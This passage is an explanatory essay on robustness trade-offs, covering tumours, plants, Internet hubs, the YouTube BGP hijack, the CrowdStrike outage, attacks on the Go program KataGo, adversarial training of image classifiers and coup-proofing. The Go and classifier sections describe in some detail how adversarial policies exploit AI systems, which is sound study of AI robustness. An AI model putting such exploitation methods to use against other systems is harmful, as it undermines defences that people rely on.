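The idea that fragile mechanisms make good drug targets came from the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who also argued that a tumour is itself robust, meaning that it can keep growing despite treatment. *Mathematical modeling of tumor therapy with oncolytic viruses* gives two main reasons. A tumour's cells vary, so a drug that kills most of them may leave some that it can't harm, and the tumour can grow back from these. Tumour cells also have feedback controls that help them survive adverse conditions, including drugs.

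Cancer cells inherit many of the body's defences against stress, and these can also protect them from treatment. *Comparisons of Robustness and Sensitivity between Cancer and Normal Cells* describes how p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, takes part in several feedback loops that interact with many other signals in the cell. Such overlapping loops reduce the effect of any single disturbance. *How the evolution of multicellularity set the stage for cancer* describes how genes that evolved with multicellular life restrain older growth genes in healthy tissue, while in tumours the older genes suppress the newer ones.

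The defences are still robust, but they now protect a tumour that harms the body. This kind of drug resistance is a created threat, because it would not exist without the defences. Removing them from every cell would not help, since healthy cells need them too. The definition of robustness from earlier sections must therefore also specify whose purposes the robust property serves.

Kitano proposed looking for the tumour's own weak points. *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* (Bianconi, Baldelli and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm, based on Kitano's definition of robustness, that searches for such points, with lung cancer as one application. But a weak point is useful only if healthy cells can tolerate an attack on it, and Nayak and colleagues did not examine the safety of their targets.

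### Are organisms optimized at all?

The plant biologist Olivier Hamant rejects the premise of this approach, arguing in *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation* (2024) that evolution has no goal and does not produce optimized organisms. Plants waste more than 98 percent of the solar energy they receive. Their development is full of randomness, delay and duplicated parts, and some of their control circuits send contradictory signals. Hamant thinks plants are robust because they are inefficient, and that high robustness is incompatible with high efficiency.

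Part of this agrees with the glycolysis model, in which a cell with more enzymes than it needs is less efficient but more robust. It also corrects a careless reading of highly optimized tolerance, in which evolution tunes organisms for output alone and leaves them brittle. Selection may still have tuned plants despite their low photosynthetic efficiency, because it acts on survival and reproduction, and a plant short of water or nutrients may gain little by capturing more light. Carlson and Doyle's theory doesn't require perfection either, since even their short-sighted forester produced a highly tuned forest.

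But if every inefficiency could count as the best solution to some unknown problem, no observation could show that an organism was not optimized. Researchers have to say in advance what an inefficient feature protects against and then remove the feature, as Knibbe and colleagues did with the regulation of glycolysis.

A less efficient cell is not always more robust. Siami and colleagues point out that if a pathway uses more ATP for the same return, its minimum response to disturbances gets worse. With k = 3 and g = 0, doubling q from 1 to 2 doubles that minimum from 1/3 to 2/3. Devoting more resources to the later enzymes also makes the cell less efficient, but it lowers the minimum and so makes the cell more robust.

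The claim that robustness against one threat requires a sacrifice elsewhere therefore has to count the resources used for the defence. If a cell strengthens its control of PFK and changes nothing else, the lasting error in its ATP level shrinks but the level fluctuates more, so the cell has exchanged one threat for another. If it also makes more of the later enzymes, it can reduce both the error and the fluctuation, but it uses energy and material that could have gone to growth. The exchange between threats is unavoidable only for a cell that lacks the resources to make the extra enzymes or has not evolved the second inhibition.

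## The Internet: random failures, targeted attacks and shared dependencies

Engineers protect the Internet with spare capacity, much as a cell can protect its energy supply with extra enzymes. If a cable breaks or a router (a machine that directs traffic) fails, data can usually take another path. In 2000 three physicists argued that the pattern of connections that helps the network tolerate random failures also makes it vulnerable to attackers who can choose which parts to destroy.

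### Networks that depend on hubs

In the preprint of *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, they placed the links at random, so most nodes had about four. They grew the second one node at a time, with new nodes more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a "scale-free" network, in which the number of links per node follows a power law, so most nodes have only a few links and a few hubs have a great many.

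They then removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between the remaining ones. Removing 5 percent at random did not change this average in the scale-free network, because a random choice nearly always picks a node with few links. Removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. In the random network, the choice of nodes hardly mattered.

Under attack, the scale-free network also broke into fragments after losing 18 percent of its nodes, compared with 28 percent for the random network. Under random losses it shed single nodes slowly and never broke up suddenly, though there was a faint sign of a threshold at around 75 percent. On a map of the real Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5 percent at random had no effect, but removing the 2.5 percent with the most links more than tripled the average distance between nodes. Removing about 3 percent of the nodes this way, fewer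 than 200, broke the network apart.

Albert and colleagues concluded that networks gain tolerance of errors by becoming more vulnerable to attacks. In their models there is a trade-off, since both networks have the same number of nodes and links and each withstands a different threat better. But they considered only whether a path existed, not how much traffic it could carry.

### Why real hubs are at the edge

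Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, built four small networks with the same list of link counts. One had its hubs, the routers with many links, in the centre. Another imitated Abilene, an American academic network whose backbone joined routers in 11 cities. Its core was a sparse mesh of fast routers with few links each, and its hubs were at the edge.

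Engineers have good reasons to build networks the second way. A router can process only so much data per second, so the more links it has, the slower each must be. Long cables are expensive, so it is cheaper to gather the traffic of many users near their homes and offices and send it across the country on a few fast lines.

To compare the networks, Doyle and colleagues calculated how much traffic each could carry without overloading any router. The network modelled on Abilene could carry 576 billion bits per second, nearly 120 times as much as the 4.9 billion for the one with central hubs. The hubs reached their limit while most of the other routers carried little traffic.

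Next they removed routers one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss would do the most damage, and rerouted the traffic. The network with central hubs was as fragile as Albert and colleagues had predicted. The one modelled on Abilene held up well, and even after heavy damage it carried more traffic than the hub network did intact. When it lost a router with many links, only that router's own users were cut off, and their connections were slow.

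Doyle and colleagues also swapped random pairs of links while keeping each router's number of links the same. The efficient network quickly lost its performance, while the network with central hubs hardly improved. This is close to the test Carlson and Doyle had suggested for telling design from chance. According to *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, every high-performance network under these assumptions about traffic and routers would have its hubs at the edge and routers with few links at the core.

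The reply does not settle everything, because it concerns routers, while each node on the Internet map that Albert and colleagues used was a whole network, such as an Internet provider. Removing one of those nodes would mean shutting down all of a company's routers at once, which is much harder than destroying one machine. Even for maps of this kind, *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* (2019) found that link counts alone do not determine how well a network withstands attack. Nevertheless, the original claim was still being repeated in 2019, when *Towards attack tolerant networks* credited Albert and colleagues with showing a weakness in the Internet's router network, which they had not mapped.

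### A false route to YouTube

According to Doyle and colleagues, the Internet's real fragility lies in its protocols, the rules machines use to cooperate. They distinguish components that "fail off", by disappearing, from components that "fail on", by continuing to run but misbehaving. The Internet easily works around a router that disappears, but a router that gives false directions is more dangerous because other routers may follow them.

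Each network on the Internet announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on. If two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block because it is more specific. In February 2008, as Brown and Zmijewski (2008) recount in *Pakistan Telecom Hijacks YouTube*, Pakistan's government decided to block YouTube. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a reconstruction by the registry for Internet addresses in Europe, gives the sequence on 24 February, in Universal Time:

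- **18:47.** YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses. Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them, including all three that belonged to the website. PCCW Global, which connected Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the world, passed the announcement on without checking it, as the industry site CircleID reported. Within two minutes the false route had spread as far as it ever would, and traffic for YouTube was going to Pakistan from around the world.
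- **20:07.** YouTube announced the same 256 addresses. The two blocks were now equally specific, so other rules, such as a preference for shorter paths, decided between them, and some traffic still went to Pakistan.
- **20:18.** YouTube announced two blocks of 128 addresses. These took priority wherever they arrived, but RIPE NCC found one of them at only 21 of its monitoring points, compared with 105 for the block of 256.
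- **21:01.** PCCW Global withdrew all the routes that originated with Pakistan Telecom, which ended the diversion after 2 hours and 14 minutes.

If Pakistan Telecom's equipment had stopped working, YouTube would have stayed online for nearly everyone outside Pakistan. The false route spread because networks automatically accept one another's announcements, which is also how they find a new path when a cable breaks. Automatic rerouting therefore created the threat, but operators did not have to accept the threat to keep automatic rerouting. RIPE NCC notes that they could have stopped such an announcement from spreading by configuring their routers appropriately.

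Many networks now check announcements against digital records of who may announce which addresses. On 28 August 2026 an attacker got past this check and diverted traffic meant for Softaculous, a company that sells software for web hosting. Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* explains that the false announcement named the rightful network, Hetzner, as the final destination. Hetzner's record also allowed announcements for address blocks as small as the one the attacker used, so the false announcement passed the check.

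Encryption certificates, a second line of defence, did not expose the impostor because issuing them depended on the same routes that the attacker had falsified. The issuing authority tests whether an applicant controls a website by connecting to it, and its test followed the false route to the attacker's server. The attacker got a valid certificate and used it to deliver a malicious software update to a handful of customers' servers. According to the company's own account, *Security Incident* (alons, 2026), the attack lasted about 33 hours, with an 11-hour pause, and at its peak diverted traffic from about 72 percent of 368 monitoring points.

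### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, Falcon, a security program sold by the American company CrowdStrike, disabled millions of the computers it was supposed to protect. No attacker was involved. Falcon watches for signs of an attack, and on Windows part of it runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. That part starts early to catch malicious software that also starts early. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

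CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a February 2024 version of Falcon. This version introduced a type of detection rule that could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never tried to read it.

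One of the rules in the July update required a particular value for the 21st item. When Falcon tried to read that item, it read past the end of the list into memory it was not allowed to access, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had checked the file with an automatic validator, but the validator was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 items. Earlier tests had not exposed the mismatch because their rules also accepted any value for the last item.

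The company blames a combination of the mismatch, a missing check on the length of the list, and the lack of a test for the 21st item. It also concedes that it should have released such files in stages. The Stack, a technology news site, criticised it for relying on the validator instead of testing the updates on real machines.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 Universal Time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024), it affected 8.5 million Windows devices that received it in the next 78 minutes. It disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

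### Why identical backups fail together

An airline with a spare check-in server can keep working when a disk breaks, since two disks rarely break on the same day. The spare did not help on 19 July if it also ran Windows and Falcon and received the same file. This is a common-mode failure, like the software fault that crashed both of Ariane 5's computers.

Suppose that each server fails independently on 1 percent of days, and that on 0.1 percent of days a flaw in its software stops every server running that software. The table shows the chance that all the servers are down on a given day.

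| Servers | Chance that all are down |
|---|---|
| One | 110 in 10,000 |
| Two with the same software | 11 in 10,000 |
| Ten with the same software | 10 in 10,000 |
| Two with different software | 1.2 in 10,000 |

The second server removes most of the risk from broken hardware, but the next eight reduce the total risk very little, because it can't fall below the risk from the flaw that all the copies share, so two different servers are safer than ten identical ones. The same arithmetic would apply to a state that ran copies of one AI system in every ministry.

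The figure for different software assumes that the two programs share no flaw or dependency, which is often hard to know. Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram are separate services, but all three went down together in 2021. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes how the addresses of their shared infrastructure had become unreachable.

### The costs of diversity and staged updates

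Diversity in operating systems limited the damage in July 2024. Falcon also runs on Linux and macOS, but according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, those versions do not use the faulty file, and their users had no outage. An organization that wants this protection has to buy, test and repair two systems and train its staff on both.

A more diverse system will also have more failures, though smaller ones. Suppose an airline runs one security product on half of its check-in desks and another on the rest, and each product has a one-in-1,000 chance of a disabling fault on any day. The chance that all the desks stop falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, but the chance that half of them stop rises from almost zero to about two in 1,000. On average, the airline loses as many desks as it would with a single product. Diversity is worthwhile only if losing every desk is more than twice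 as bad as losing half, which it probably is if passengers can move to another queue. Newman and colleagues' forest owner had a similar reason to give up some yield to avoid the largest fires.

Diversity can do harm when the aim is to keep a secret. If every desk gives access to the same passenger records, a thief needs a flaw in only one of the two products. Using both therefore makes the airline more robust against outages but more fragile against theft.

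With staged updates, a company sends a new file to a small group of machines, checks for problems, and then moves on to larger groups. CrowdStrike adopted this method after the outage. If the first group had contained 1 percent of the machines, the July file might have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike had explained in an earlier summary that frequent updates let security products adapt quickly to new attacks. But staged updates delay that protection, most of all for the last group.

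Staging therefore reduces some of the risk of a bad update but leaves machines exposed to new attacks for longer. The delay need not be long, because a file that crashes machines almost immediately will do so in the first group, before the others receive it. CrowdStrike also made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it, which prevents this kind of crash without delaying any update.

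Malicious updates are harder to catch this way, because an attacker can write one that does nothing until it has reached every group. On 2 November 2026 someone used stolen credentials to enter the system that distributes updates for cPGuard, a security program for web servers. According to OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026), the intruder sent out a malicious script as an update, and the company detected it within 12 hours. Zorz (2026) reports in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* that nearly 3,000 servers were affected. Customers who delayed every update by a day would probably have avoided the script, but they would also have received every genuine repair a day later.

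An intruder who controls the distribution system might also be able to skip the stages, unless customers set the delay themselves. CrowdStrike now lets them choose when and where to install these files. Customers who wait benefit from those who install first, but if most waited, fewer machines would be left to reveal a fault.

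## Go programs trained against known attacks

Security companies keep updating their products because attackers change their methods. In the board game Go, researchers can measure how much such updates achieve by training a new attacker against each version of a program and counting the games the attacker wins.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source program, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses these to search possible continuations. Each step of this search is called a "visit". At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

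Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how the copy's network would respond to any position, but it could not see the network's weights.

The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, although its training took only 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, this attacker lost all its next 1,000 games.

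The researchers trained another attacker against the patched program. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 95.7 percent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and 97.3 percent against KataGo without the patch. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which each move would take more than an hour on a high-end home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until just before it lost the ring.

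The attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. It wins only by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47 percent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

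Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining the program to beat it. The third used a different type of neural network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected that this made it misjudge large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

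All three programs did well against the original attacker. The retrained KataGo never lost to it, the nine-round program largely resisted the attackers it had trained against, and the transformer lost only 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. The table shows how they did against new attackers, and its last column compares the computation used to train the attacker with that used to train the program.

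| Program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
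| Nine rounds of retraining | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences helped. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81 percent at 512 visits to 4 percent at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had won 97 percent of its games against the undefended program. But none of the three programs withstood every new attacker, and nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The programs did not generalize from one ring attack to the others, as a person who has learned to stop one can.

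### Were the holes already there?

In the nine-round experiment, every attacker that could beat one version of the program could also beat all the earlier ones, so the retraining had removed some weaknesses and left others. One commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an online summary of the first attack, had compared retraining to squeezing a balloon, because it seemed only to move the weakness around. If that were so, a new attacker should have beaten the retrained program but lost to older versions, which would not yet have had the new weakness.

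The evidence is less direct for the gift attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where an obscure rule then prevents it from recapturing. KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so retraining may not have created the flaw, even though the attacker seemed to work only on recent networks. According to Tseng and colleagues, the developer thinks it more likely that the attacker had just specialized in beating one version.

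KataGo's developer explains these weaknesses in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later experiments. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets too little practice with them. They also come in an enormous number of varieties, which differ in size, what lies inside them and how close each group is to capture. An attacker needs to find only one or two that KataGo misjudges. The rule behind the gift attack matters in fewer than one position in a thousand, so the network apparently never learned when to take it into account.

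This threat is neglected, much like the rare sparks in Carlson and Doyle's forest model. Practice games are limited, and self-play uses nearly all of them on common positions. Nobody chose this allocation deliberately, but it has the same effect of leaving rare threats poorly defended.

One attacker did exploit something close to a created threat. The attacker passes on its first few moves. The nine-round program could win immediately by passing too, but a setting that makes KataGo cautious about passing prevents this. With the setting turned off, the attack no longer works when the attacker plays black. Tseng and colleagues expect that training without the setting would have produced a different ring attack.

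The nine-round program may also have lost some of its ordinary skill. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat it in 66 percent of games. Attackers supplied 18 percent of the games in its retraining, which left less practice against normal play. The researchers also simplified the training in other ways that could have weakened it. KataGo's official networks, which devoted only a few tenths of a percent of their practice games to the kind of positions attackers exploit, kept getting stronger. The rules of Go don't force a choice between strength and robustness, since a perfect player would be both as strong as possible and impossible to exploit.

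### Training image classifiers against one kind of change

Image classifiers allow more controlled comparisons, because researchers can train a network against one kind of attack and test the same network on others. An attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the network mislabels it. In adversarial training, researchers train the network on pictures altered this way.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that a trade-off between robustness to two kinds of attack is unavoidable in an artificial task with one strong clue and many weak ones. An attacker who may change every clue slightly can reverse all the weak clues but not the strong one, so a classifier that relies on the weak clues is vulnerable. Relying on the strong clue leaves the classifier vulnerable to an attacker who may make one large change, which can reverse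 that clue but hardly affects the average of the weak ones. They showed that no classifier's average accuracy against the two attackers can be better than guessing.

Tramèr and Boneh then tested networks on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. An undefended network labelled 95.7 percent of normal pictures correctly, but none when an attacker changed every pixel slightly or changed fewer pixels by larger amounts. A network trained against the first attack scored 71 percent under that attack and about 19 percent under the second. When the attacker rotated and shifted the pictures, the trained network scored about 9 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for the undefended one. Training against one attack thus left the network weak against the others, but no weaker than before. However, they cite earlier experiments in which training against one kind of change increased vulnerability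 to another.

A network trained against both kinds of pixel change got 61.1 percent of pictures right when the attacker could choose the more damaging change for each one. It could have reached 66.2 percent if the two defences did not conflict, so the conflict lowered its score by about five percentage points. Another network, trained against slight pixel changes and rotations, scored 65.7 percent when the attacker had to choose between them but 56 percent when the attacker could blend them, so preparing for each attack separately did not fully prepare it for a combination.

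In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) varied the strength of the training. They tested the networks on 100 classes of photographs with six attacks that the networks had not been trained against, including artificial fog, snow and warping. A score of 100 means a network does as well under an attack as the best networks trained specifically against that attack.

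| Largest change per pixel in training | Accuracy on normal pictures | Score against the attack used in training | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training tripled the score against unfamiliar attacks. Between 4 and 16, the defence traded some of that robustness for more robustness to the familiar attack. But even the most heavily trained network handled unfamiliar attacks more than twice as well as the undefended one. Someone who tested only the familiar attack would have missed the decline and trained the network too heavily.

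Kang and colleagues found that AugMix, which mixes randomly altered versions of each training picture, raised a different network's score against unfamiliar attacks from 13.2 to 23.2. The network's accuracy on normal pictures also rose, from 94.2 to 95.1 percent. Its score against unfamiliar attacks was still far below those of networks with adversarial training.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

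Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had introduced the task with one strong clue and many weak ones to show that robustness sometimes conflicts with accuracy. Suppose the strong clue is right 95 percent of the time. Each weak clue is almost useless alone, but their average is right more than 99 percent of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate on normal examples, but an attacker can reverse its answer by shifting every weak clue slightly.

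No cleverer classifier can escape this. Take an example from class A in which the strong clue correctly points to A. Once the attacker has reversed the weak clues, it looks exactly like a normal example from class B with a misleading strong clue. A classifier has to give both the same answer, so it must get one of them wrong. The first kind is 19 times as common as the second, because the strong clue is right 95 times for every 5 times it is wrong. If a classifier makes errors on a share δ of normal examples, its accuracy under attack can therefore be at most

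0.95/0.05 × δ = 19δ.

In this task, a classifier that is 99 percent accurate on normal examples can be at most 19 percent accurate under attack, and one that is 96 percent accurate on normal examples can reach at most 76 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95 percent accurate both on normal examples and under attack, so giving up about four points of normal accuracy greatly increases robustness.

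*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that accuracy and robustness don't conflict if the classes are far enough apart. If the attacker can't change a picture enough to bring it as close to another class as to its own, a classifier that chooses the nearest class is right on every picture, attacked or not. This does not contradict the result of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in their task overlap. People can recognize most pictures despite small changes, which suggests that accurate and robust classification is possible for many real tasks.

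But a learner may not be able to find such a classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple learning method reaches perfect accuracy on normal examples. According to the paper, these two facts do not show that a learner could find the robust classifier from data.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the conflict to shortcuts, clues that predict the right answer only under the conditions that produced the training data. For example, a network might recognize cows by the grass around them and fail to recognize one on a beach. Removing such shortcuts lowers accuracy on pictures like those in the training data but raises it on others. The paper recommends training networks to rely on causes, which still predict the right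 answer when conditions change. On this view, robust networks appear less accurate partly because they are tested under the same conditions in which they were trained.

### Fixed programs and programs that keep learning

In the Go experiments, the attacker always practised against a frozen copy of the defending program. This favours the attacker, who can take months to find a weakness and then exploit it indefinitely, whereas a defender who retrains can remove it. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to its training. By May, one attacker's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's had fallen from 91 to 0 percent at 512 visits.

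Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to find a new weakness after each repair, and the defender needs 10 days to notice and fix it. The program is then exposed for 10 days in every 40. A program that was never updated would be exposed permanently after the first 30 days.

However, retraining has to address the specific weakness being attacked. One of the attackers in the table trained against successive KataGo releases from August to December 2023, and it kept winning despite routine updates until the developer added the attacker's positions to KataGo's training. The defender therefore has to find the weaknesses, either by being attacked or by searching for them first.

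Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computation to train attackers as to train the program to beat them. They suggest finding attacks with less computation, so that a program can practise against many more of them, or improving how well it generalizes from a few. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one method that takes less computation, MADRID, which searches for situations that a program handles badly and doesn't need to train an attacker. AI that searched a state's own defences for holes would face the same problem of finding enough of them with limited computation.

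A defender can also keep the program secret, which makes it harder for attackers to practice against it. Without further training, the original ring attacker won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But secrecy offers limited protection if the programs share a weakness. One of Wang's coauthors, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games, then beat KataGo and Leela Zero without computer help.

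It is still unclear whether more training would eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. Wang and colleagues thought this plausible because attacking the retrained program took more computation for each gain in win rate. In December 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still cited the KataGo attack as evidence that such programs are vulnerable. But Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024.

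A Go program can lose a game, learn from it and play again. But if the first successful attack would be fatal, retraining afterwards doesn't help, so the defender has to find the weakness before an attacker does.

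## Armies organized to prevent coups

A ruler who loses power in a coup seldom gets another chance, so many rulers reorganize their armed forces in advance to make a coup harder. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. It is a response to the guardianship dilemma. Unless AI can replace soldiers, a ruler needs an army to defeat rebels and invaders, but an army strong enough to do that may also be strong enough to overthrow the ruler.

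Keeping an army creates the threat of a military coup, but few rulers can do without an army. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures from earlier research showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A ruler who reduces this threat by weakening the army becomes more vulnerable to rebels or invaders.

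### How rulers make a coup harder

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their regimes from coups. There were 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. In a successful coup, a small group inside the state seizes a few key positions and everyone else quickly accepts the new rulers, and coup-proofing makes both steps harder.

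Rulers divide their armed forces so that no commander controls enough troops to take the capital. They create a parallel force with heavy weapons and a chain of command that bypasses the defence ministry. This force only needs to be able to defeat the army units that could reach the capital quickly. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near the borders and put National Guard garrisons between the army and the capital. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein added a Special Republican Guard after the 1991 Gulf War to protect the regime from other forces, including the ordinary Republican Guard.

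Rulers fill these units with relatives or with members of their own tribe, religion or ethnic group, who would have much to lose under a new government. The size of the group limits this method. Alawites, the religious minority to which Syria's Assad family belongs, made up 12 percent of the population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 49 had joined the security forces, there would have been about 18 of them for every 1,000 Syrians, fewer than the 20 that an internal conflict like the one in Northern Ireland might require. A minority can therefore staff the guards and the secret police, but a large army has to recruit from groups the ruler trusts less.

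Rulers apply the same idea to individuals by promoting officers for loyalty. Saddam Hussein used party files that recorded members' tribal ties to put trusted associates in key posts and keep suspects out. Rulers also set up several security agencies to watch the officers and one another. Iraq created more agencies after June 1973, when Nazim Kzar, the regime's only security chief, nearly succeeded in a coup.

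*Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth, 2016) says that rulers may also rotate commanders often and restrict joint training and contact between branches. Officers then have less chance to build a following or coordinate a plot. The three regimes Quinlivan studied nevertheless gave their officers a thorough technical education. Skilled officers would realize that they needed many units to overcome the parallel force, and the more conspirators they recruited, the more likely the security agencies were to discover the plot.

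A parallel force can become a threat to the regime it was meant to protect. In late 1983 Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, fell ill and began to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, which Assad had created to protect the regime and which had more troops in Damascus than any other force. Assad brought other elite units into the city, and Rifaat backed down after a confrontation that lasted weeks. Assad had needed more counterweights to contain the first, much as engineers add a new layer of protection to fix a flaw in the last one.

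### Whether counterweights prevent coups

Erica De Bruin compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (Duck of Minerva, *6+1 Questions*). In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) combined statistics with sixteen case studies and found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have counterweights to the army. This was mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist, and less because plotters had difficulty coordinating.

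Counterweights do not seem to discourage coup attempts, however, and De Bruin told Hamilton College that they can even provoke them. The risk of an attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new counterweight, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. The review adds that De Bruin could not rule out that this may be because rulers create counterweights when a coup is already likely.

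This selection effect could be large. Suppose that 100 rulers each have a 20 percent chance of facing a coup attempt next year and 400 others each have a 2 percent chance. Half of the high-risk rulers create a counterweight, but only ten of the others do. Even if the counterweights have no effect, about 17 percent of the rulers who created one will face an attempt, compared with 4 percent of the rest. The same bias could hide a benefit, because rulers who create a counterweight and then face an average risk may have started with a much higher one.

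Rulers also choose when to counterbalance the army. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the idea that timing is essential to success, because the army may retaliate. If rulers wait until the army is too weak to do so, observers will attribute that weakness to the counterweight even though it was already there.

Other studies give mixed results. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers the world from 1961 to 2000, found that coup-proofing deterred coups. According to Sudduth's summary of that study, countries with large paramilitary forces relative to the army had fewer attempts, but the number of rival military organizations made no difference. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that sophisticated coup-proofing ended runs of repeated coups and kept rulers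 in office longer, but the general risk of a coup remained high.

### Worse performance in war

When Syria and Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, each had several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack, while Syria gave them to the Republican Guards and two armoured divisions in reserve, so its front-line divisions attacked without them. Nearly all of the Syrian T-62s eventually fought, but only after Syria had lost the advantage of surprise. Quinlivan found that individual units in parallel forces can be very good. The damage occurs at a higher level, when the best troops are in the wrong place or answer to a different command. Iraq's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

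In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) looked for such effects across many battles. They expected coup-proofing to harm soldiers' leadership, initiative and coordination. They found that the more a country had coup-proofed its army relative to its opponent, the worse it fought. Sudduth explains that they measured performance by the number of attackers killed for each defender killed, so a higher figure meant a less effective attacker. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* finds that coup-proofing regimes are also substantially less likely to win wars between states, even after accounting for regime type and material strength.

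Neither result rules out selection. A state with corrupt officers and a history of defeat may have more coups, and therefore more coup-proofing, and would fight badly in any case. The data are also crude. Most statistical studies count rival forces using an annual handbook whose country experts define those forces inconsistently, according to Sudduth, and the studies leave out most other kinds of coup-proofing.

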